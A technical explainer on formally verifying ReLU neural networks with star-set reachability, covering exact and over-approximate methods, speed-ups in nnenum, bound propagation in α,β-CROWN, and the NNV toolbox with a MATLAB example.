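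Tran and colleagues state that a safety check on a network with N ReLUs requires solving 2ᴺ LPs in the worst case, one for each activation pattern. Each cut adds one inequality, but the number of predicate variables never grows. If the input set has p inequalities and the unsafe set has s, each LP therefore has at most N + p + s inequalities.

### Recovering every counterexample

The exact steps add no predicate variables, so constraints on α remain constraints on the input. An input x = c + Vα keeps the same α through every affine map and every split, and at each split it goes into a piece whose inequality α satisfies. Its output f(x) therefore appears in some output star with the same α. Conversely, the steps only add inequalities, so any α in an output star also satisfies the original constraints and defines an input in X.

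To find every counterexample, the program intersects each output star with the unsafe set U, which adds inequalities on α. It then combines the resulting constraints with the centre and basis of the original input star to get a set of inputs. The union of these sets is exactly the set of inputs in X that lead to U.

Suppose the unsafe set in the two-neuron example is y ≥ 1.5. Since α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂, the constraints can be read directly as regions of the input square:

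| Active neurons | y | Inputs with y ≥ 1.5 | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | x₁ ≥ 0.75 and −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | (0.75, −0.75), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1), (0.5, −1) |
| Neither | 0 | None | None |

The three polygons are a trapezoid along the right side of the square and a small triangle at each end of it. Together they cover 9/64 of the square, or about 14 per cent. Their union has a dent on its left side, so no single polytope could describe it.

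Tran and colleagues also did this for one of the collision-avoidance networks, using a property chosen so that the network would violate it. The reachable set had 421 stars, 60 of which intersected the unsafe region. Building the complete set of counterexamples from the reachable set took about one second. They suggest using such sets to retrain a network. Random testing often finds a single counterexample with less computation, so the extra work is mainly useful when an engineer needs to know how far a failure extends.

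This works only if the exact analysis finishes. Approximate stars introduce predicate variables that stand for neuron outputs instead of inputs, so an unsafe α may not correspond to any real counterexample.

### The first comparison with polyhedra

In 2019, Tran and colleagues compared stars with the older polyhedron method on 17 verification problems from the collision-avoidance networks. Both methods used 90 processor cores. The star method solved all seven problems on which the polyhedron method reached its one-hour limit. On the other ten, stars were 36 to 80 times faster, with an average of about 50. The paper reports an average of more than 70, which includes six of the timeouts, counted as if the polyhedron method had finished in exactly an hour.

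The comparison used the same networks and hardware, so it is good evidence that the set representation mattered. It is now mainly of historical interest because later work made the star method much faster.

### Solving fewer linear programs

In the 2019 experiments, computing the reachable set took about 95 per cent of the verification time on average, and checking it against the unsafe set took the rest. A large part of the computation is finding neuron ranges, which takes up to two LPs per neuron for every star. Most of the later savings come from avoiding these LPs.

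If the program knows that each α_j lies between a_j and b_j, it can estimate a neuron's range by ignoring all the other constraints:

l′ = c_i + Σ min(V_ij a_j, V_ij b_j)

u′ = c_i + Σ max(V_ij a_j, V_ij b_j)

The true range lies inside [l′, u′]. If l′ ≥ 0 or u′ ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and needs no LP. Otherwise the program solves LPs as before, so the result stays exact.

This test is called a zonotope pre-filter because ignoring the other constraints turns the star into a larger zonotope. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) added it to NNV by attaching an outer zonotope to each star. In *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*, they report running times 20 to 1,400 times shorter than Reluplex's.

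The estimate is exact before the first cut if X is a box, but cuts make it looser. In the two-neuron example, suppose another neuron in the same layer receives x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. On the piece where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, its input runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is always active. The pre-filter uses only the intervals of α₁ and α₂, so it gets a range from −1.5 to 2.5 and can't rule out a split.

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) combined the pre-filter with several other techniques in a separate tool called nnenum. They call the exact algorithm "path enumeration" because each output star corresponds to one path of active and inactive neurons.

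Carrying a single concrete point along with each star can reduce the number of LPs. If neuron i has a positive value at that point, its maximum must also be positive, so only the minimum needs an LP. If the minimum is negative, the neuron is unstable, and the program has established this with one LP instead of two. It needs both LPs only if the value at the point is exactly zero.

The program can also find the ranges of all the neurons in a layer before making any cuts. A neuron that is stable over a star is stable over every piece of it, so the program doesn't have to check that neuron again. After each cut, it computes new ranges only for the neurons that might still cause a split.

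Bak and colleagues also shrink the intervals [a_j, b_j] after a cut, which makes the pre-filter more accurate. They tried two methods. The first solves two LPs for each predicate variable and finds the smallest possible box. The second uses only the newest inequality and needs no LPs, but it can miss reductions that depend on several inequalities together. When both neurons in the example are active, the constraints α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 together imply α₁ ≥ 0. Neither constraint implies this alone, so only the first method would raise the lower bound of α₁ from −1 to 0.

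Finally, nnenum changes the order of the search. The 2019 algorithm finishes one layer for all stars before starting the next. Nnenum follows one star to the output before returning to the others, which uses less memory and can expose a violation early. On one violated property, this depth-first search found a violation in 0.7 seconds, while the layer-by-layer search found none in ten minutes. However, stopping at the first violation does not produce the complete set of counterexamples.

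### Measured speed-ups

Bak and colleagues tested each change on 180 problems, four properties on each of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem on a laptop. The layer-by-layer search solved about 90. Depth-first search raised this to about 120, and the pre-filter and concrete points together raised it to about 145. With all the changes and 12 threads, nnenum solved all 180.

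Their detailed measurements show how the changes add up on a single problem. These are the times for property 3 on network 3-2, which they proved safe:

| Changes included so far | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer search, checking two copies of each star for emptiness | 578 |
| Depth-first search | 537 |
| Neuron ranges from LPs instead of copies | 226 |
| A concrete point with each star | 117 |
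| Zonotope pre-filter | 53 |
| Ranges for a whole layer at once | 40 |
| Shrinking the intervals without LPs | 36 |
| 12 threads | 8 |

Shrinking the intervals with LPs took 59 seconds here, longer than not shrinking them. It saved time on some other problems, but the version without LPs was faster overall. Bak and colleagues expect both versions to take longer with more inputs, especially the one that uses LPs.

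On another property, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV's exact method took 12,576 seconds, about 140 times as long, though both explored the same 338,600 paths. The tools also differ in programming language and implementation, so the ratio doesn't measure the algorithmic changes alone. The step-by-step times are better evidence of the effect of those changes.

All these measures make each star cheaper to process, but they don't reduce the number of stars in the exact reachable set.

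### Processing stars in parallel

In 2019, Tran and colleagues measured how much extra cores speed up the exact star method, using property 3 on network 2-8. The method took 790 seconds on one core, somewhat longer than Reluplex's 653. It took 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 on 90. Going from one core to ten made it almost ten times faster, but adding another 80 made it only about 2.6 times faster again.

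The algorithm processes the stars of one layer in parallel before moving to the next layer. Some cores may therefore sit idle while others finish, which could explain part of the diminishing return.

Nnenum has no such waiting point between layers. Each thread keeps its own collection of unfinished stars, and when one runs out, the others move some of theirs to a shared queue. Bak and colleagues tested this on a problem with 484,555 paths. One thread on the laptop took 655 seconds, and a server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds. Until every physical core was in use, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the run time on each machine.

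### Other piecewise-linear functions

For other piecewise-linear activation functions, the exact step on a star again changes only c, V and the constraints. Suppose the function is f(x) = m_k x + s_k on the k-th interval. For each interval that the neuron's range touches, the program:

1. adds the inequalities that keep x_i inside the interval;
2. multiplies c_i and the row V_i by m_k;
3. adds s_k to c_i.

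ReLU has two pieces, with slopes 0 and 1. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, set out this general rule and work through several common functions:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope γ instead of setting them to zero. An unstable neuron still gives two stars, but the program scales the row V_i by γ in one of them and doesn't erase it.
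- Hard tanh clips its input between two limits, usually −1 and 1. It can give three stars: one unchanged, and one flattened at each limit.
- Hard sigmoid is 0 below one limit, 1 above another, and a straight line in between. It can also give three stars.
- The unit step jumps from one constant to another, so both of its stars are flat.

Besides satlin, NNV supports leaky ReLU and satlins, which clips to the range from −1 to 1.

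None of these steps adds a predicate variable, so the method for recovering every counterexample still works. The exact steps are also the same for unbounded input sets. The worst-case number of stars grows faster with more pieces per neuron, since N neurons with three pieces each can produce 3ᴺ stars.

When a star is split for the unit step, one of the two pieces needs a strict inequality. If both use "≤" constraints, both contain the points on the dividing line. This doesn't matter for ReLU, because both pieces give the same output there. For the unit step, the pieces give different values on that line and only one is correct, so the result may include outputs that the network never produces.

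A separate C++ implementation by Antal and colleagues gives some evidence about the exact star method outside NNV. The workshop version of their work, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023), tests it on eight ReLU networks for keeping a drone at a set height, with two properties each. The exact method proved the property in nine of the 16 cases and found it violated in three. The other four reached the 48-hour limit, even though these networks have only two or three hidden layers.

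## Over-approximate reachable sets

At an unstable neuron, an over-approximate analysis replaces the graph of ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it, and continues with a single set instead of splitting it. The number of sets never grows, so computation time stays polynomial. But the final set may include outputs that the network cannot produce, so the analysis may fail to prove some true properties.

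The methods differ mainly in the shape they use to enclose the reachable set. A convenient way to compare them is the two-neuron example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the square [−1, 1]². Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, and the exact range of y is [0, 2].

### The triangle relaxation

Let z be the input of an unstable neuron, with range [l, u], and let h be its output. Over this range, the graph of ReLU is a segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) followed by a segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides give three inequalities:

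h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two constraints hold for every ReLU. The third describes the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). The triangle's area is −ul/2, so the relaxation adds little over-approximation when the input range barely crosses zero.

In the example, the third inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Summing it over both neurons gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this upper bound equals x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound is 0. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangles allow each of them to output 1.5.

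### The approximate star step

To apply the triangle to neuron i of a star, the program finds l and u with two LPs, as in the exact step. If the neuron is unstable, the program adds one predicate variable, h, which stands for the neuron's output. Substituting z = c_i + V_i α into the triangle's inequalities gives three new constraints, with λ = u/(u − l):

−h ≤ 0

V_i α − h ≤ −c_i

h − λV_i α ≤ λ(c_i − l)

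The program then sets c_i and the row V_i to zero and adds a basis vector for h, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

Two published versions of this algorithm have misprints in the third constraint. Tran et al. (2019) print λl(1 − c_i) on the right-hand side, although the comment beside it states the correct condition. In the example, the printed value would make the star empty, so every property would seem to hold. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) gives the correct right-hand side but the wrong sign for h, which leaves h with no upper limit. When implementing this step, it is safer to derive the constraint from the triangle than to copy it from either paper.

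In the worst case, a network with N neurons adds N variables and 3N constraints to the input star. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs and a box of five inputs, the resulting star can have 305 variables and 910 constraints, while an exact star has five variables. The approximate method processes only one star, but its LPs grow from layer to layer. This method is NNV's default, according to the tool's documentation (VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*).

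### Zonotopes and intervals

The triangle is not symmetric, so zonotopes need another shape. The usual choice is a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u. Suppose the other two sides have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The lower side must not pass above (0, 0), and the upper side must not pass below (l, 0) or (u, u). The tightest choice for a given λ is

λz ≤ h ≤ λz + max(−λl, u − λu)

The gap between the sides is smallest when the two terms in the maximum are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l). The parallelogram then shares its upper side with the triangle and has twice the triangle's area. The program writes

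h = λz + μ + με, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and −1 ≤ ε ≤ 1

so each unstable neuron adds one variable, ε, with its own interval. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the same rule and points out that λ = 0 gives the interval approximation, a box with h between 0 and u.

In the example, h = z/2 + 1/2 + ε/2 for each neuron, so

y = x₁ + 1 + (ε₁ + ε₂)/2

which runs from −1 to 3. The upper bound is the same as the triangle's. The lower bound is worse because the parallelogram allows negative outputs, which no ReLU produces.

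The zonotope method is fast because it avoids solving linear programs. In Tran and colleagues' 2019 experiments, it took about a tenth of a second or less per problem, compared with more than five seconds for the approximate star method.

Interval analysis takes even less computation. It records only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, without tracking how the neurons depend on each other. In the example, this gives the range [0, 4] for y.

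### The single lower line of DeepPoly

DeepPoly, a method researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2019, keeps the triangle's upper side and whichever of its two lower sides leaves the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 with h ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with h ≥ z, so DeepPoly uses h ≥ z when u is larger than −l.

With exactly one lower and one upper line per neuron, the program can find bounds by substitution. To find an upper bound on y, it takes the formula for y in terms of the last hidden layer and replaces each h with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each h with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is an affine function of the neuron inputs z, which are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs. The program repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then sets each input to the end of its interval that gives the larger value.

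For the example, this again gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The two possible lower lines leave equal areas here but give different lower bounds on y. Using h ≥ 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0, while using h ≥ z for both gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only y ≥ −2.

Three true claims about y separate the methods:

| Method | Range of y | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≥ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | Proved | Proved | Proved |
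| Triangle (approximate star) | [0, 3] | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| DeepPoly with h ≥ 0 | [0, 3] | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| DeepPoly with h ≥ z | [−2, 3] | Unknown | Proved | Unknown |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | Unknown | Proved | Unknown |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | Unknown | Unknown | Proved |

Neither zonotopes nor intervals are always better. Both ranges are sound, so a program can compute both and intersect them, which here gives [0, 3].

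### How error accumulates across layers

Suppose the next layer has a single neuron that computes ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron always outputs 0. The triangle relaxation only shows that y ≤ 3, so the computed range of the neuron's input is −2.5 to 0.5. The program therefore treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it too, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on its output. With intervals, the upper bound is 1.5.

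Errors in early layers therefore widen the ranges of later neurons, which makes their triangle relaxations larger. They also make stable neurons look unstable, which adds unnecessary relaxations. Large weights then magnify these errors.

Tran and colleagues tested how much this matters on networks that read handwritten digits. For one image of the digit 1, they searched for the largest change per pixel at which each method could still prove the network robust:

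| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

With one hidden layer, every method starts from exact neuron ranges and reaches the same value, and the methods differ only on the deeper networks. On the first network, the exact method proved robustness up to at least 0.0058 before it ran out of memory, so even the approximate star failed to verify a good part of the true margin. One image is weak evidence for the sizes of these gaps, but the pattern matches the analysis.

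### Relaxed stars

The relaxed star method solves only some of the LPs for neuron ranges. For the remaining neurons, it builds the triangle from the zonotope pre-filter's estimated range, even if that range crosses zero.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* introduced the relaxed star for networks that label every pixel of an image. The user sets a relaxation factor between 0 and 1. At 0 the program solves every LP and produces the ordinary approximate star, and at 1 it solves none. An estimated range always contains the true one, and a wider range gives a larger triangle. The relaxed star therefore contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains.

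In the two-neuron example, relaxation changes nothing in the first layer, because estimates over a box are exact. It does affect the extra neuron ReLU(y − 2.5). The variables for h₁ and h₂ each have the interval [0, 2], so the estimated range of the neuron's input is −2.5 to 1.5. The LPs would have given −2.5 to 0.5. The wider triangle has the upper side

h ≤ 0.375(z + 2.5)

The star's other constraints still imply z ≤ 0.5, so the output bound is 1.125. This is looser than the 0.5 from the LPs but tighter than the 1.5 from intervals, because the star keeps the constraints that were not used in the estimate.

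### What "unknown" means

An "unknown" verdict isn't evidence that the network is unsafe. The claim y ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5, yet no approximate method in the table proves it. In the 2020 comparison by Tran and colleagues, the approximate-star method left one property undecided for 16 networks, 13 of which were safe.

Approximate stars also lose the exact set of counterexamples. As Demarchi and Guidotti point out, the added predicate variables invalidate the theorem behind it.

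For the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, the example's approximate star contains unsafe points whenever x₁ ≥ 0.5. This region covers a quarter of the input square but contains no counterexamples.

Every real counterexample must still lie in the input region that the star marks. For the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5, that region is x₁ ≥ −0.5, or 48/64 of the square, while the true counterexamples fill 9/64. A lower bound on y gives a region that contains only counterexamples. Since y ≥ 2x₁ everywhere, every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 is a counterexample, and these inputs fill 8/64 of the square. *A Unifying PREiMage APproximation Framework for Neural Networks* turns this idea into an algorithm that computes both an inner and an outer approximation and improves them by splitting.

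### Splitting only where necessary

When a verifier returns "unknown", it can split the problem and try again on the parts. In the example, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 3 over the whole square, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

One way to tighten the bound is to split the input set, which narrows the neuron ranges. If the program cuts the square at x₁ = 0, the triangles give y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right. The left bound is low enough to prove the claim there, so only the right half needs another cut. Cutting it at x₂ = 0 gives two smaller squares with y ≤ 2.5 on each, which completes the proof with three pieces.

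Another way is to split on a neuron. On the part of the square where the first neuron is inactive, the triangle for the second neuron gives y ≤ 2, so that part needs no further splitting. Where the first neuron is active, the bound is still 3. Splitting this part on the second neuron leaves no unstable neurons, and the bound drops to 2. The proof again takes three pieces, whereas the exact reachable set has four.

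Input splitting is most useful for networks with few inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for a five-input collision-avoidance network but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a network that reads 784 pixels. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth with the number of inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe verifiers that use both methods. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once. It also repeatedly encloses the unsafe inputs so that later steps work on a smaller set.

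The tool nnenum mixes exact and approximate stars within one search, which its developer Stanley Bak named execution-guided overapproximation. It starts with exact stars. When a star reaches an unstable neuron, nnenum can try to carry it through the rest of the network without splitting. If the resulting set does not intersect the unsafe set, nnenum discards the star, along with all the pieces that exact analysis would have made from it. Otherwise, it splits the star exactly and continues with the two halves. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) explains that he combines the methods because neither splitting nor using a single over-approximating set is always better. NNV also moves from coarse to exact methods, but it applies each one to the whole problem.

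*nnenum* (2021) reports that the textbook version of abstraction refinement made verification slower because of a cascade of over-approximation error. An attempt that begins early in the network still has hundreds of neurons to pass through, so it is likely to fail, wasting the work. The nnenum tool therefore uses several approximations of different precision. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three kinds of zonotope and the triangle star, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) adds a method with single lower and upper lines, similar to DeepPoly.

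Choosing which neurons to treat exactly is also difficult. Demarchi and Guidotti's tool, NeVer2, can approximate some neurons with triangles and split others. They tried using spurious counterexamples to choose which neurons to split. NeVer2 picks an unsafe point from the approximate output set and searches for an input that produces it. If it finds only an input whose output comes close, it ranks the neurons by the areas of their triangles and by how much each contributes to that output, then splits the highest-ranked ones. In experiments on the collision-avoidance networks, this did no better than their earlier rule.

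Hybrid zonotopes allow the same choice without making separate sets. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps some unstable ReLUs exact and uses triangles for the others to avoid adding binary variables. According to the paper, using triangles for all unstable ReLUs tends to make the sets much too large.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

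α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development the University of Illinois leads, doesn't compute a reachable set. It extends the substitution method that DeepPoly uses. To prove y ≤ 2.5, it computes an upper bound on y over the input set. If the bound is above 2.5, it splits the problem, usually on an unstable ReLU, and bounds y on each part. It drops every part whose bound is low enough and splits the others again. This is branch and bound. The property is proved when no parts remain.

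The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lower lines. DeepPoly chooses between h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but h ≥ az is valid for any slope a between 0 and 1. If both neurons in the example have slope a, then y ≥ 2ax₁, which is at least −2a. A slope of 1 gives −2, a slope of ½ gives the zonotope's bound of −1, and a slope of 0 gives the exact bound. α,β-CROWN starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that tightens the bound. It does this for the hidden neurons' ranges and the output bound together, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

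The β refers to the constraints that splits create. On the part of the square where both neurons are active, y = 2x₁. Plain substitution forgets the split and minimises 2x₁ over the whole square, which gives −2. But z₁ and z₂ are never negative on this part, so subtracting multiples of them still gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂, with β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≥ 0

Setting β₁ = β₂ = 1 makes the right-hand side zero everywhere, and zero is the exact minimum. The program also tunes these multipliers by gradient ascent, so it can account for splits without solving an LP.

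A third technique adds cutting planes, inequalities that relate several neurons at once. In the example,

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

holds for every input in the square and immediately gives y ≤ 2. The triangles cannot imply this inequality, because each describes only one neuron. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

The substitution steps are mostly matrix operations, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many parts at once. NNV's star methods run only on the CPU.

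An exact star analysis keeps every output together with the inputs that produce it. An approximate star analysis keeps a single set that contains all the real outputs but doesn't distinguish them from spurious ones. An engineer can reuse this set to check other properties, as with the exact set, or pass it to a model of the controlled system. Bound propagation keeps only a linear bound for each output expression in the specification. Branch and bound then discards each part of the problem once its bound is tight enough to prove the property there, so a finished run leaves only a verdict and perhaps one counterexample. Like Reluplex, a branch-and-bound verifier needs a new run for each property, although it can reuse the neuron ranges it found for the same input set.

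Some tools now use both. Vibecheck, which two of nnenum's developers entered in the 2026 competition, combines star sets and zonotopes with slope optimisation and branch and bound on a GPU.

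## What the NNV toolbox contains and how it is used

NNV provides star sets, zonotopes and several related representations through one MATLAB interface. The user loads a trained network, describes the inputs and the unsafe outputs, and picks a method by name. Tran and colleagues chose MATLAB partly because engineers already design many control systems in it.

### The computation engine and the analyzer

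The toolbox has two modules. The computation engine produces reachable sets, and the analyzer checks and plots them.

In the engine, a network constructor reads a trained network and builds an object that holds its layers. The reachability solvers pass an input set through these layers one by one, and an evaluator runs the network on single inputs. For closed-loop verification, another constructor combines the network object with a model of the controlled system.

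The analyzer contains a visualizer, a safety checker and a falsifier. The safety checker intersects the reachable set with the unsafe set. If the reachable set is exact, the checker can return "violated" and supply all the counterexamples. If the set is an over-approximation and the result is inconclusive, the falsifier runs the evaluator on chosen inputs to look for an unsafe output. A "violated" verdict after an approximate analysis therefore always comes with a specific counterexample.

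Each layer has its own function for computing reachable sets. According to VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods*, this function uses the name of the chosen method to select which code to run. NNV relies on outside software, including the Multi-Parametric Toolbox for polytopes and CORA for nonlinear differential equations. It solves LPs with MATLAB's linprog unless the user selects another solver, such as the free GLPK or the commercial Gurobi.

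### From a network file to a verdict

NNV takes its two inputs in the field's standard formats. An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file stores the layers and weights of a network trained in any common framework. A VNN-LIB file states the specification. For the two-label classifier from the first section, with ε = 1, the conditions in the VNN-LIB file would be:

```
(assert (>= X_0 1.0)) (assert (<= X_0 3.0))
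(assert (>= X_1 2.0)) (assert (<= X_1 4.0))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so Y_0 is the score for A and Y_1 the score for B. The first two lines describe the input square, and the last describes the unsafe outputs, where B scores at least as high as A.

The following MATLAB code loads both files and checks the property. It follows the workflow in VeriVITAL's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*:

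```matlab
dlnet = importNetworkFromONNX('classifier.onnx', InputDataFormats='BC');
net = matlab2nnv(dlnet);                        % NNV network object

[lb, ub, prop] = load_vnnlib('robust.vnnlib');  % input box, unsafe outputs
X = Star(lb, ub);

opts = struct;
opts.reachMethod = 'approx-star';
R = net.reach(X, opts);                         % reachable set

verdict = verify_specification(R, prop{1});     % 1, 0 or 2
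```

The setting 'BC' marks the input as a plain list of numbers, not an image. The loader turns the VNN-LIB file into lower bounds (1, 2), upper bounds (3, 4) and a half-space. The star then passes through the network, and the last line tests whether the result intersects the half-space. A verdict of 1 means "proved", 0 means "violated" and 2 means "unknown". If the specification has several unsafe half-spaces joined by "or", as robustness with more than two labels does, the user has to check each one. A single call to `verify_vnnlib` can replace the manual steps.

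The approximate star is precise enough in this example. The second neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4. A's lead over B is x₁ + x₂ − h₂ − 2, so it is at least 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 2.75. The minimum of this lower bound over the square is 0.5, while the true smallest lead is 1. Since the bound is positive, the verdict is 1.

NNV can also report the range of each output, but here the ranges alone would not rule out a tie at 3, because A's score runs from 3 to 7 and B's from 2 to 3. The star rules out the tie because it records how the two scores depend on the same inputs.

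VeriVITAL's documentation tutorial, *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, misleadingly describes the output conditions as the safety requirement, with y₁ ≤ y₂ meaning that the first score must not exceed the second. NNV's checker and the competition both treat the same half-space as the unsafe region. An engineer who wrote the requirement itself into the file would therefore get "violated" for a network that always meets it.

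### Choosing a method

The options correspond to the exact and approximate analyses in the previous two sections:

| Option | Reachable set | Possible result of the set check |
|---|---|---|
| exact-star | Union of stars | Proved or violated |
| approx-star | One star | Proved or unknown |
| approx-star with a relaxation factor (relax-star) | One larger star, fewer LPs | Proved or unknown |
| abs-dom | One star, with ranges found as in DeepPoly | Proved or unknown |
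| approx-zono | One zonotope, no LPs | Proved or unknown |

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes four rules for choosing the neurons for which relax-star still solves an LP. One rule picks neurons at random, and the others use a neuron's estimated range, its bounds or the area of its triangle.

Tumlin and colleagues compared several of these options on 50 specifications from a reinforcement-learning benchmark. They also ran the AI Verification Library, a commercial product from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB:

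| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timeout | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact-star | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 |
| approx-star | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| relax-star, half the LPs skipped | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| MathWorks library | 20 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0.04 |

On these networks, exact analysis settled only one more case than approx-star and took almost 40 times as long. Skipping half the LPs did not reduce the number of cases settled, though the same setting proves far fewer properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The MathWorks library was at a disadvantage because it offers only interval bounds for specifications of this kind.

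The library also has a DeepPoly method for classifier robustness, and the two tools' results were closer on this task. On a small residual network that classifies handwritten digits, both proved all 25 images robust at each of four perturbation sizes. The library took about 10 seconds each time. NNV, again skipping half the LPs, took 6 seconds for the smallest perturbation and 35 for the largest. Larger input sets usually make more neurons unstable, which would explain the increase in NNV's running time.

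### The competition procedure

A user who does not know which option will work can try them in order of cost. The Vanderbilt team does this in the annual competition, according to its own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, and return "violated" if one of them produces an unsafe output.
2. Compute a relaxed star, and return "proved" if it misses the unsafe set.
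3. If the result is still open, compute the tighter approximate star.
4. If that fails too, run the exact analysis where the network is small enough.

The process ends when it reaches a definite verdict or runs out of time. For some benchmarks, the team skips the early steps and starts with a more precise method.

Sampling comes first because it is fast and because the approximate steps cannot establish a violation by themselves. The competition script draws 100 random inputs, according to VeriVITAL. That can easily be too few. For the classifier above with ε = 1.75, the counterexamples fill 1/98 of the input square, so 100 uniform samples would include one about 64 per cent of the time. If they included none, both approximate steps would return "unknown", and only the exact analysis would find the violation. If the network were also too large for exact analysis, NNV would return no verdict.

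*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that the NNV team used the same approach for every benchmark, without tuning. By 2025, the team chose the starting method to suit the benchmark and had added a probabilistic method for large networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Three versions

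NNV 1.0, published in 2020, covered feed-forward networks, convolutional networks and control systems with a feed-forward network as the controller. It could analyze networks with ReLU or satlin activations exactly, and it computed over-approximations for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. It could also compute the exact reachable sets of a control system if the controlled system was linear and discrete-time.

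Version 2.0 followed in 2023 and added support for recurrent networks, segmentation networks and neural ODEs. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a hidden state from each step to the next. NNV computes a star for each hidden state from the previous star and the new input, so it does not copy the network for each step. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, and NNV reports the percentage of pixels whose label it can prove correct under the allowed changes. A neural ODE contains a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation.

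The 2023 version also made the tool easier to use. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced an external converter with direct loading of ONNX files, added a VNN-LIB reader, and merged the separate classes for different networks into one.

In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues introduced NNV3, which added support for changes to a network's weights (ModelStar), video and three-dimensional images (VolumeStar), graph neural networks (GraphStar) and fairness properties (FairNNV). It also has a probabilistic mode that uses samples and returns verdicts that hold only with a stated probability. NNV3 handles time series of variable length by taking the union of the reachable sets for every allowed length. Most of these methods already existed as separate prototypes, each with its own interface, and NNV3 combines them in one framework.

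A proof from NNV also depends on the correctness of its code. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* lists 833 automated tests, all of which pass. They run 48.6 per cent of the code overall, but 86 per cent of the network code and 89 per cent of the set code, where a bug would do the most harm to a proof. These results do not prove that NNV computes every set correctly.

### One template for images, videos, graphs and weights

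All the set types in NNV3 have the form of a star, a centre plus a combination of basis elements whose coefficients α_i satisfy linear inequalities. They differ only in what the centre and basis elements are. In an ordinary star, these are vectors of n numbers. An ImageStar uses images, which have a height, a width and a number of colour channels. A VolumeStar uses videos or stacks of image slices, which add one more dimension. For a video, the centre is the original video, and each basis element describes one way it may change. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the inequalities are |α_i| ≤ ε.

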